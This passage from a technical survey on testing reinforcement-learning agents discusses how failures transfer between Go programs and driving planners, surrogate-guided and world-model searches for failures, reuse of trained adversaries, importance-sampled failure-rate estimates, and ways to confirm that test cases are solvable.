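The adversary that beat KataGo did far worse against programs it had not trained against. Wang and colleagues ran it unchanged against two other superhuman programs, and it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted the other programs' moves. But the adversary loses to amateurs and should win essentially no games against programs this strong, so these wins are evidence that the programs share a weakness with KataGo.

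People could exploit the same weakness in other programs much more easily. One member of Wang's team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

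All these programs probably use convolutional neural networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. That could explain why they all misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a strong Go program that uses a vision transformer instead. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program. After further training against it, the adversary won 78%, even though the program searched much more deeply than in the first test.

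So the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may rarely meet such rings. Different developers built these programs but trained them in much the same way.

The adversary chooses its moves during the game and can adapt, so these win rates aren't strictly transfer rates. Its exact way of playing rarely worked on another program, but the general idea of the ring worked on many. An old failure may therefore be more useful as the starting point for a short new search than as a fixed test.

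### Driving systems

Most of the recent evidence on separately developed systems comes from self-driving planners, the programs that decide where the car goes next. Many of them learn by imitating recorded driving rather than by trial and error, but the question is still whether they fail in the same situations.

In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) altered recorded traffic scenes so that another vehicle cut in, tailgated or blocked the way. They kept a scene only if the car could still have driven its original route safely. The average collision rates of four planners rose to between 9 and 26 times their normal level, and they report that dangerous behaviour found for one planner often transfers to others. But the highest of these average rates was only 7%, so all four planners can collide more often without colliding in the same scenes.

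Even when only overall failure rates are available, they limit how high the transfer rate can be. If P and Q run the same test cases, the cases that both fail can't outnumber those that Q fails, so

rate from P to Q ≤ (share Q fails) ÷ (share P fails).

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives failure rates for two learned planners on scenes in which the vehicle ahead brakes. On 82 scenes from one collection, Flow Planner failed 57% and Diffusion Planner failed 28%. On 64 scenes from another, the rates were 42% and 11%. At most about half of Flow Planner's failures in the first collection could recur in Diffusion Planner, and about a quarter in the second. Anywhere from none to all of Diffusion Planner's failures could recur in Flow Planner.

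Failures can also be common to one group of planners and absent from another. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares eight planners on the same scenarios. In scenarios of one type, leaving a parking space, three planners averaged less than 2 points out of 100, four scored 100 and one scored 88.5. The bottom three must therefore have failed nearly all the same scenarios, and the four with perfect scores passed them all. An average transfer rate over all eight planners would not be accurate for either group.

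Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, generated scenes tailored to each of two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They built a fast imitation of each planner that reused its decision-making network, then searched for scenes in which another vehicle would endanger that planner. They discarded scenes with no safe way out and retrained the planner on 50 of the rest. This cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate on a separate benchmark by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training it on SparseDrive's scenes instead cut the rate by only 6.7 points.

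About a third of the benefit therefore carried over. This suggests that the search found problems particular to each planner, even though both planners do the same job and began with high collision rates on the benchmark. The figure isn't the rate at which failures transfer, however, because a planner can learn from a scene it already passes, or fail a scene and learn little from it.

### What raises or lowers the transfer rate

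How closely two policies are related doesn't predict the transfer rate on its own. The rate was 23.5% between separate PPO runs in Breakout, about 62% from earlier to later versions in DonkeyCar, and 98% from PPO to A2C on Hopper. These figures come from different tasks and search methods, so we can't tell from them how much relatedness matters. Huang and colleagues kept the games the same and found that more closely related policies shared more weaknesses, but they measured lost return on altered images rather than how often failures recurred.

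The strength of the second policy has a more certain effect on the transfer rate. A policy that fails few of the test cases can't share many of a weaker policy's failures, whatever caused them. The transfer rate should therefore fall as a project's policies improve, even if the remaining failures are the ones most policies share. Most tests found on an early, weak policy will probably stop exposing failures as training goes on.

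The rate at which failures recur can depend as much on the choice of test cases as on the choice of policies. The rate is probably higher when test cases start in a crisis and stop after a few steps, and impossible cases also raise it. A high rate is therefore good evidence that the policies share a weakness only if the cases are known to be solvable and the second policy fails them much more often than comparable cases chosen at random.

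Training a policy on old failures can push their recurrence rate close to zero while the weakness remains, as happened with KataGo. A low rate between two versions of a policy is encouraging only if the later version did not train on the test cases, or if a new search for similar failures also finds few.

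## The cost of testing each policy afresh, and what earlier failures can save

Because old failures recur only some of the time, many testers run a new search for every policy. The number of episodes this takes depends mainly on how rare the failures are. If a policy fails once in N episodes, random testing needs N episodes on average to find one failure, and about 3N for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car maker for whom a single accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need to drive the car at least 100 million miles before releasing it, and at least as far again to test a new version of the driving policy.

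### One failure in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues measured how much random testing it takes to find a failure in two simulated tasks. In the first, a humanoid robot has to stay standing, and a test case is the pose it starts in. In the second, a car has to drive around a track without hitting a wall, and a test case is the shape of the track. They tested five policies for each task. The median humanoid policy was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and failed once in every 110,000. Random testing took about 77 hours to find one failure. To have a 95% chance of finding any, a tester would need to run about 330,000 episodes, more than the policy was trained on. Testers usually stop long before that, and would probably conclude that the robot never falls.

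The driving policies were less reliable. The median one failed once in 1,000 episodes, and random testing took 2.7 hours to find a failure.

Testing time multiplies when a project has many versions to choose from. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid policy from different points in its training and ran 160,000 random episodes with each. The eight million episodes took 231 days of processor time, and two versions still had no recorded failures. Testing only the final version would have taken less time, but reliability rose and fell during training, and the final version was not particularly reliable.

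### Learning from weaker versions

Early versions of a policy fail far more often than the finished one, and developers can record those failures during training with little extra work. Uesato and colleagues used such records to train a network that estimates f(x, agent), the probability that a given version of the policy fails from starting state x. The network's inputs are the starting state, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the policy's actions. They left out data from the beginning of training, when the policy fails very often. A network like this is a *surrogate*, a learned model that takes little compute and predicts whether a policy will fail a test case without running the test.

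The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples of dangerous states. Uesato and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why weaker versions can supply them. Suppose that

f(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent),

where g(x) measures how dangerous the starting state is and h(agent) how prone that version is to failure. Take two poses, one with g = 0.5 and the other with g = 0.05. An early version with h = 0.2 fails from them 10% and 1% of the time. A finished version with h = 0.0002 fails 0.01% and 0.001% of the time. The first pose is ten times as dangerous for both versions, but the early version produces a thousand times as many failures from which to learn this.

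The search depends only on g, because the tester wants to start from the most dangerous state available, and multiplying every state's score by the same h doesn't change which score is highest. The surrogate can therefore select the right tests even if its estimate of the finished policy's failure rate is far off. Real failures don't factorise this neatly, since some states stop being dangerous during training. A flexible network can learn this too, but only if the log contains enough failures to show it.

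For the humanoid, the search draws 10,000 random poses, runs the policy from the pose with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats with new poses until the robot falls. The search took 33 episodes per failure for the median policy.

| Median policy | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes per failure, with the surrogate | 5 | 33 |
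| Time per failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time per failure, with the surrogate | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the surrogate | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The first humanoid failure came about 61 times sooner than with random testing, even including the time to train the surrogate. Drawing 100,000 poses each time instead of 10,000 further reduced the number of episodes per failure, to 11. Uesato and colleagues had used the surrogate to help pick the humanoid versions in this comparison as the most reliable. That probably made the search harder, because those versions had already done well in states with a high predicted risk.

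Replaying old failures is a simpler way to use the same log. Uesato and colleagues reran the humanoid policies from poses that had led to failures in training, starting with the most recent. The median was about 10,000 episodes per failure. Random testing needed eleven times as many, and the surrogate-guided search needed about 1/300 as many. One policy didn't fail from any of the old poses, so they had to fall back on random testing. The surrogate-guided search still found failures in that policy, and it needed at most 56 episodes per failure for any of the five policies. The policy had apparently learned to handle the replayed poses but not others like them.

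Replaying earlier failures did not help with the driving policies, which had trained on harder tracks than the test used. Fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed on in training could occur in the test, and the finished policies passed those.

### Estimating how often a policy fails

A tester may want to know a policy's failure rate as well as find examples of failure. Starting only from dangerous states would make the policy look much worse than it is, so the tester has to correct for the choice of states. *Importance sampling* does this by giving each test a weight. If the tester runs n episodes from starting states x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is

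estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xₜ) cₜ, where w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x).

Here cₜ is 1 if episode t failed and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how often state x occurs in ordinary use, and q(x) is how often the tester chooses it.

Suppose 1% of starting states are dangerous, and the policy fails in 10% of episodes that start in them and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary episodes would contain one failure on average. If the tester starts half the episodes in dangerous states, 1,000 episodes would contain about 50 failures. Each failure has weight 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is still 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%, but it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

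Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) multiplied by the square root of the true failure probability. A state that is four times as likely to cause a failure should therefore appear only twice as often as it would in ordinary use. They substitute the surrogate's prediction for the true probability. The weight then becomes

w(x) = (average of √f over ordinary states) ÷ √f(x),

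and a common factor h(agent) cancels, just as it did in the search. The estimate is correct on average whatever surrogate the tester uses, as long as no failing state has a predicted probability of zero. But a poor surrogate makes the estimate erratic. In the example, if the supposedly safe states did contain a rare failure, it would have a weight of 1.98, 99 times that of a failure in the dangerous group. Most test runs would miss it and report too low a rate.

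In the humanoid task, the weighted method needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. At the simulator's speed, that is about ten hours instead of 15 days. The figure for random testing is what we would expect if a policy fails once in 110,000 episodes, because 510,000 episodes would then contain between four and five failures on average, just enough to make at least two about 95% likely. For driving, the weighted method needed 750 episodes and random testing 11,000.

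The humanoid saving is 34-fold, far below the 3,100-fold saving in the search for one failure. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, but an accurate estimate has to cover every common kind. The estimates converged on rates that Uesato and colleagues had measured separately with 20 million random episodes, which is good evidence that the surrogate did not miss a large group of failures.

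They also used the method to choose among the 50 humanoid versions. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing gave no way to choose among them. Using the surrogate-guided estimates with the same number of episodes, they chose a version more than three times as reliable.

### Reusing an adversary's experience

Many failures depend on what happens during an episode as well as on how it starts. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) train an adversary that disturbs the environment at every step. In one task, the adversary controls a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. It receives a reward of 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and a small penalty for unlikely movements, so it learns to cause plausible collisions. For each state, it learns the Q-value, or expected future reward, of every available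 disturbance.

The usual approach is to train a new adversary whenever the system under test changes, which in these experiments meant three million training steps. Corso and Kochenderfer instead keep the earlier adversaries' Q-values, Q₁ to Qₖ, and combine them with a new set:

Q(s) = w₀(s) Q_new(s) + w₁(s) Q₁(s) + … + wₖ(s) Qₖ(s).

The *attention weights* w₀ to wₖ add up to one, and a small network learns to set them for each state s. An old adversary can therefore have a large weight in states where its experience still applies and almost none elsewhere. Q_new starts from scratch and covers whatever the old adversaries can't. This method, called A2T, already existed for other uses of reinforcement learning.

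Corso and Kochenderfer expected reusing adversaries to work differently for two kinds of change. In the first, a system improves from version to version. Some old failures disappear and others need more precise disturbances, but much of what the last adversary learned still applies. In the second, successive systems are about equally good but behave differently. Disturbances that make one fail may not affect the next, even if both share a broader weakness. For this case, they added two learned transformations to each old adversary, one applied to the state fed into its Q-function and one to the Q-values that the function outputs. They compare this to reusing a route through a maze that has been reflected across its diagonal. The old directions work only if the agent reflects both its position and the directions.

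Corso and Kochenderfer tried both sorts of change in the pedestrian task and in a grid game where the adversary chases the system under test. In the grid game, the improving system was a policy saved at ten points in its training, and A2T halved the adversary's training steps for some versions. In the pedestrian task, A2T cut the number of steps more than tenfold in some cases. But the car in that task followed fixed rules and had an artificial blind spot, which they narrowed with each version but kept in the same direction. Any collision that used the remaining blind spot had also been possible in earlier versions, so this was an unusually easy case for reuse.

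Reuse could also work less well than starting afresh. For comparable systems in the grid game, which differed in the positions of their walls and goals, plain A2T needed more steps than starting afresh, while A2T with the added transformations needed up to 50% fewer. The transformations also helped with many of the comparable cars, whose blind spots pointed in different directions, but gave slightly worse results than plain A2T for the improving system in the grid game. The simplest form of reuse, which retrains only the last layer of the previous adversary's network, usually gave a better start, but in three of the four experiments it never became as effective as an adversary trained from scratch for the same number of steps.

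All these savings exclude the computation used to train the earlier adversaries, on the grounds that the developers would have needed them anyway. That is reasonable for a team that tests every version, but a team that starts testing at its tenth version has no earlier adversaries to reuse.

### INDAGO: improving old failures

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) also used the training log but improved the search for failures. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a classifier on the logged test cases and their outcomes. It then changes a test case repeatedly to raise its predicted probability of failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues pick the riskiest case from a random batch. The most effective versions of INDAGO start from logged failures and change the feature that most affects the prediction.

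In the parking task, for example, a car may have failed during training because another car stood beside its target slot. The finished policy may pass that case but fail again if the search turns the car being parked to face away from the slot.

Biagiola and Tonella tested INDAGO on the parking, humanoid and DonkeyCar tasks that Xu and colleagues later used. In their tests the humanoid has to walk, and its policy fails much more often than the standing policies above. Each method produced 100 test cases, and the table shows how many of them the finished policy failed, averaged over ten repetitions.

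| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found more failures than hill climbing, which improves one case at a time, but its failures were often alike. In DonkeyCar, its 42 failures scored 13 out of 100 for how evenly they spread over different kinds of driving behaviour, while the 11 from hill climbing scored 87.

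INDAGO achieved this with weak classifiers. Only 24% of the parking cases that its classifier predicted would fail had failed in the log, and it caught only 17% of the logged failures. A search can still work with such a classifier because it needs only a rough direction. The failures were also avoidable, because the policies learned to pass when Biagiola and Tonella trained them further on those cases.

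Plain replay gave mixed results again. It produced 31 failures in the parking task, more than either search, but only one with the humanoid and 13 in DonkeyCar, about as many as hill climbing. The replayed failures and the new ones tended to fall into different clusters of behaviour, so Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both.

They then made the training conditions easier so that the logged failures would be less useful. Replay now found one failure in parking, one with the humanoid and two in DonkeyCar. A search from random cases found 3, 12 and 10, in the same order, when the surrogate learned from near misses as well as failures, for instance from how far the car had strayed from the middle of the road. A team whose policy rarely fails in training can therefore still learn from its log if it can measure how close each episode came to failure.

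Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, changed INDAGO's genetic search to favour test cases unlike those it had already selected. In parking, the median number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10, but the number of distinct kinds of failure rose from 5 to 7, which is probably more useful for the same amount of testing. In DonkeyCar, the number of kinds rose from 3 to 5.5, and the search found its first failure in a third of the time. With the humanoid, both versions found only one kind.

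### DreamTest: predicting the whole episode

INDAGO's classifier learns only from each test case and its outcome. Xu and colleagues designed DreamTest to also use the rest of the log, which records what the agent observed and did at every step. They train a *world model*, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold.

For a new test case, the world model first computes an internal state from the starting configuration. It then predicts the policy's next action and the state that follows, and repeats this until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit. At each step it also estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. Neither the simulator nor the policy runs during this process. The score for an imagined episode is

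score = Σ (probability of ending at step t) × (probability of failure if it ends at step t).

Suppose a parking episode has a 20% chance of ending at step 10, probably in a collision (failure probability 0.9), and an 80% chance of ending at step 30, probably with the car parked (failure probability 0.1). The score is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes because the world model's predictions are partly random.

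Following the whole episode helps most when the outcome depends on a long series of actions. In DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues removed the imagined episodes and predicted failure directly from the network's encoding of the road. Accuracy fell from 0.393 to 0.177, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.115. With the humanoid, accuracy hardly changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

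Xu and colleagues compared search methods by giving each one 50 simulator runs and counting only *novel failures*, whose test cases did not match any logged failure to four decimal places. Each surrogate in the table averages the scores of ten models and is paired with the search method that worked best for it.

| Novel failures per 50 runs | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
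| Best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | 4 at most | under 1 |
| Replay of logged failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replay scores zero by definition, since none of its cases is new. DreamTest's lead over the best other surrogate is statistically significant in parking and DonkeyCar but could be due to chance in the humanoid task. The lead also depends on the search method. Hill climbing was best for parking, while ranking 3,000 random cases was best for the other two tasks. A tester with a new task wouldn't know in advance which method to choose.

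Counting only novel failures greatly reduces the totals. In DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of logged failures. INDAGO's genetic algorithm found 42 failures in the same task, but its search also started with logged failures, so many of these may be copies too.

The low score for random testing in DonkeyCar is harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged roads, the finished policy failed 12.8% of them. That rate would give about six failures in 50 runs, but random testing found fewer than one, so the logged roads were apparently harder than the random ones. Part of the advantage over random testing may therefore come from knowing which roads are hard in general, which is much easier to learn than where one policy is weak.

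One world model takes about 20 minutes to train for parking or the humanoid and about an hour for DonkeyCar, while INDAGO's classifier trains in less than ten minutes. Once trained, a world model scores a test case in about a millisecond. A complete search with 50 simulator runs takes between 2 and 30 minutes with ranking, and up to two hours with the genetic algorithm. Hill climbing takes 30 to 60 minutes in parking, but 30 to 40 hours in DonkeyCar because most of its changes produce invalid roads.

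If the ten world models for parking train one after another, DreamTest takes about four hours to find 14.5 failures. Random testing would need about 1,450 runs to find as many, so DreamTest is faster only if each run takes more than about ten seconds. Xu and colleagues say a run can take tens of seconds, and tests on a real robot take longer still. For a small game that finishes in milliseconds, random testing would be faster. A single world model is a good compromise, since it found 10.2 parking failures with a tenth of the training time.

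### When old and new policies fail differently

All these methods assume that old and new policies fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not be enough if the new policy's failures looked nothing like the old ones. But the failures don't have to be the same. The humanoid policy that passed every replayed pose still fell from other poses that the surrogate picked out. Replay finds failures only if the new policy still fails on the old test cases, but a surrogate can find new failures if they lie in regions similar to the old ones.

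Within one training run, the evidence for this weaker assumption is good. DreamTest learns from outcomes recorded during training, some of which no longer hold for the finished policy. If the assumption were false, DreamTest's predictions should be much worse for the finished policy than for the logged outcomes. Xu and colleagues measured how often DreamTest scored a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass. The figures were 83% for logged outcomes and 82% for the finished policy in parking, 81% and 80% with the humanoid, and 83% for both in DonkeyCar.

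The assumption is less safe when the new policy comes from elsewhere. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say that test cases chosen with a model of one agent often work poorly on agents with a different design. They propose starting with a surrogate model trained on another agent and correcting it during testing. Most tests come from states with a high predicted risk, but a fixed share come from ordinary use, regardless of predicted risk. After a set number of tests, they retrain the surrogate on the new agent's results. If testing the new agent takes too many resources to do often, they instead adjust the weights in a mixture of surrogates, which takes less data.

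The ordinary tests guarantee that the method will eventually reach failures the old surrogate missed, but this can take a long time. If one test in ten is ordinary and the new agent fails once in 110,000 ordinary episodes, the ordinary tests will find a failure about once in every 1.1 million tests of both kinds. If all the other tests go to the wrong states because of the old surrogate, finding the first failure takes about ten times as many tests as purely random testing.

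Deliberately repairing a policy can also mean that old failures no longer help find new ones, because a policy trained on every failure the surrogate found may no longer fail in the cases the surrogate selects. Retraining the surrogate on the new policy's log helps only if the remaining weaknesses caused failures or near misses during training.

Even when the assumption holds, each new policy needs its own search, and DreamTest needs a new world model for each training run. The resulting test cases are still tailored to that policy. Betten and colleagues propose building one policy-agnostic suite instead, which takes more work at the start and saves work only if it is used to test enough later policies.

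## What a policy-agnostic suite is, and how to exclude impossible tests

A policy-agnostic suite is a fixed set of test cases meant to expose weaknesses that many policies for the same task share. Betten and colleagues define the problem of building one by starting from ordinary software testing, which they describe with five elements:

⟨S, D, O, C, U⟩.

S is the system under test, and D is its domain, the set of inputs it could receive. The oracle O determines whether the system handled an input correctly. The constraints C limit the tester's resources, such as computing time. The utility function U measures how good a set of tests is, for instance by the number of faults it reveals. The tester's problem is to find the subset of D with the highest utility within the constraints.

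For a policy-agnostic suite, Betten and colleagues replace the single system S with Π, the set of all possible policies for the task. The domain becomes the set of states in the environment, while the oracle and the constraints keep their roles. The utility now depends on how difficult the tests are for policies in general and how much the tests vary, rather than on how many faults they reveal in one policy.

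Taken literally, Π is too broad. In Breakout it includes a policy that always moves the paddle left, which fails many tests that any trained policy would pass. A team cares about the policies it might train later. For these policies, a natural measure of difficulty is θ(x) from the transfer rate formula, the probability that a newly trained policy fails test x.

### How it differs from other sets of tests

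Developers rerun a regression suite after each change to a program to check that the program still does what it did before. In the invented table of five policies and six tests, such a suite for P1 could include d, because P1 passes it and its successor should too. But all five policies pass d, so d reveals no shared weakness.

A benchmark usually reports an average score over episodes that begin in ordinary starting states, so rare failures have little effect on the score. Difficult situations make up a much larger share of a policy-agnostic suite than of ordinary use, so a policy that fails 60% of the suite may rarely fail in ordinary use.

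A set of tailored failures also consists of difficult situations, but only those that a particular policy fails. Compared with the set of P1's failures, a policy-agnostic suite would put less weight on situation a, which only P1 fails, and would include situation f, which P1 passes and three other policies fail.

### Solvable, difficult and diverse

Betten and colleagues want every test in the suite to be solvable and difficult, and the suite as a whole to be diverse. An easy test that nearly every policy passes uses up a run and seldom reveals anything, and near-identical tests may all expose the same mistake.

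A test is solvable if some sequence of actions can pass it. If no sequence can, every policy fails the test, so failing it isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy. Impossible tests also make good and bad policies look more alike. Suppose 40% of a suite is impossible, and two policies fail 10% and 20% of the rest. Their failure rates on the whole suite are 46% and 52%, although the second policy fails twice as many solvable tests.

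Impossible tests can be common. Across their four games and two test generators, Betten and colleagues could confirm only about 40% to 90% of the generated tests as solvable. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) found that at least half of one policy's failures in a moon-landing game were unavoidable. Some of the test states came from random actions, which can easily put the lander in a position from which it cannot land safely.

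The demand for difficulty makes this problem worse. A search that only maximised the number of failing policies would favour impossible tests, since every policy fails them. The suite therefore needs a separate check that each test is solvable. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) discuss the closely related question of whether another policy could have done better from the same state, which they call the bug confirmation problem. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, note that answering it is as hard as finding an optimal plan. Excluding impossible tests is somewhat easier, because any passing sequence is enough, even if it is not optimal.

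### Finding a policy that passes

Betten and colleagues keep a test only if at least one policy in the selection set passes it. A pass proves that the test is solvable, because the policy's recorded actions are a solution. The proof holds for every other policy too, since solvability doesn't depend on which policy is tested.

This check adds almost no work if the team already has the policies and runs them all to measure difficulty. Training policies just for this check can take a lot of computation. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, avoid some of that computation by training a "challenger" on recorded runs of the policy under test, without further use of the simulator. They then run both policies from the same starting states and record each case in which the challenger earns more reward. Their best challengers revealed an average of 2,518 such cases per environment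 across five environments. The same method could help confirm that tests are solvable, since a pass by any policy, including a challenger, shows that a test can be passed.

When no policy passes, the result is much harder to interpret. He and colleagues argue that a challenger's failure to do better confirms that the original policy is close to optimal. That seems too strong, because the challenger learned only from the original policy's runs and may never have seen the actions that would have worked.

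Larger selection sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a newly trained policy fails a solvable test with probability θ, m independently trained policies all fail it with probability θᵐ. The table shows how often the check would discard such a test.

| Chance that one policy fails | 5 policies | 15 policies | 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | under 0.1% |
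| 99% | 95% | 86% | 37% |

The check discards few tests of medium difficulty, but it discards most of the tests that almost every policy fails, and those reveal the most widespread weaknesses. Adding more policies trained with the same script reduces this loss only slowly. It may be better to add a few policies trained in other ways, even weak ones, because a pass by any policy proves that the test is possible.

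### Searching for a passing sequence

A search program can look for a passing sequence of actions directly in the simulator. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) used depth-first search to complete levels of Super Mario Bros. The program tries one action after another until Mario dies, then goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. It stops when it completes the level.

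The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while the policies being tested had trained for several days on a computing cluster. It used only two moves, running and jumping to the right, which are enough to finish most levels. A sequence that finishes a level with these two moves still works when more are available. But if the search had failed, the level might still have been possible with the other moves.

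Only a search of every possible action sequence can prove a test impossible, which may be feasible for short tests. Breakout has three actions, and Betten and colleagues count a test as passed if the policy keeps the game going for ten steps. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and a search that reuses their shared beginnings needs at most 88,572 simulator steps per test. For 20,000 of the MDPFuzz tests, checking the roughly 37% that no policy in the selection set passed would take at most about 660 million steps, slightly more than Betten and colleagues used to train three of their policies.

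The number of sequences to search rises steeply with the length of the test and the number of actions. With six actions there are about 60 million sequences of ten, and with three actions there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of a hundred. Merging sequences that lead to the same state can save time, but most long tests still have too many to search completely. Enişer gave the search 15 minutes for each moon-landing state. If it tried everything and the lander always crashed, the crash was unavoidable, but if time ran out first, it remained unknown whether the lander could have avoided crashing. Zolfagharian and colleagues similarly point out that the Super Mario method depends on a solution that may be difficult to find.

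Randomness adds to the cost unless the tester fixes it. The same action can then lead to several different states, and the search has to repeat it to see them all. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence c is

log(1 − c) ÷ log(1 − p).

Tappler and colleagues calculate that the search must try every action 22 times in every state to have 90% confidence of seeing an outcome that has a 10% probability. If the test's key is fixed, the search needs to try each action only once in each state.

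Developers of driving systems often use substitutes that take less computation. The method in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) tries a fixed list of trajectories for the car and discards a scene if they all end in a collision. This can discard a solvable scene if the list doesn't include a trajectory that avoids a collision.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simple physical rule and tries no manoeuvres. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop. The stopping distance is v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres, where v is the car's speed and a is an assumed braking rate of 6.5 m/s², so a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 32 metres. The paper treats a positive result only as weak evidence that the driving system was at fault.

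### Passing a harder version

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to show that a test is solvable even if no policy passes it and no search solves it. The paper's tool, π-fuzz, uses *metamorphic testing*, a technique for checking programs when the correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect.

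In π-fuzz, the change makes a situation easier or harder. State t *relaxes* state s if any policy's success from s can be matched from t under the same random events, possibly by a different policy. In their highway game, for instance, the agent drives through traffic on a two-lane road. Removing a car ahead of the agent relaxes the state, because a driver who avoids a crash with the extra car there can make the same moves without it. The argument then has three steps:

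1. The policy passes the harder state s, so s is solvable.
2. Since t relaxes s, t is solvable too.
3. The policy fails t, so that failure was avoidable.

π-fuzz can start from a failure and make the situation harder, for example by adding a car, up to 500 times. Each attempt makes one small change to the original state, and if the policy passes any of the harder versions, the original failure was avoidable. The tool can also start from a pass and make the situation easier, looking for versions that the policy fails. The changes have to be small, because a policy that fails a state will probably fail a much harder one as well.

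The highway game is small enough to search exhaustively, so we can count how many avoidable failures this method misses. In Enişer's tests, the exhaustive search confirmed an average of 82.0 avoidable failures, and the harder versions alone confirmed 73.5 of them. Testing the harder versions took about 0.4 seconds per state in the highway game, 0.6 in the moon-landing game and 6.1 for a walking robot. Starting from states the policy passed revealed about 16,000 more avoidable failures in the highway game. Many of these are probably near-duplicates, since π-fuzz tries up to 500 easier versions of each state.

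Someone has to design the relaxations for each environment, and the proof holds only if they never make a solvable task unsolvable. Removing a car is clearly safe. Eniser and colleagues also treat smoother ground as easier for the walking robot, which is plausible, but nothing guarantees that a robot able to cross a rough surface can cross every smoother version of it. Eisenhut and colleagues derive relaxations automatically in classical planning, where they can use a formal description of the task, but many simulators don't have one.

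π-fuzz gives no verdict on a policy that fails both versions. Gross and colleagues point out that such relations are necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. In a shared suite, however, the pass and the failure can come from different policies. If P2 passes the highway test with the extra car, the version without that car is solvable for P1 and every later policy.

The pairs can be reused. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated 500 or 1,000 pairs for each environment before training began, then tested the policy on the same pairs about 50 times during training.

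### Solvable only with hindsight

All three methods can confirm a test that no policy could reasonably be expected to pass. Suppose an enemy in Seaquest is about to emerge in front of the submarine, at a place fixed by the test's key. A search can try one route, hit the enemy, go back and choose another, but a policy can't see the enemy in advance, and the route it chose may have been safer under most other keys. A policy might also pass such a test by luck.

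Eniser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fault. A *seed-bug* is a failure that another policy could have avoided given the same fixed set of random events. A *bug* is a state from which the policy fails more often, across all random events, than the best possible policy would. In environments without randomness, the two are the same.

Enişer checked the seed-bugs from the moon-landing game by running the policy 30 times from each of the two states. In 99% of cases, the policy failed more often from the easier state, which is good evidence of a real bug. The problem was therefore small in that game, but it could be larger where enemies appear without warning. A tester can reduce it by keeping only tests that are solvable under several keys, though each key needs its own check.

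### The test that every policy fails

Test c in the invented table is the hardest case for all these methods because all five policies fail it. Requiring at least one policy to pass would discard it. The difficulty score of Betten and colleagues would be zero for c, the same as for d, which every policy passes.

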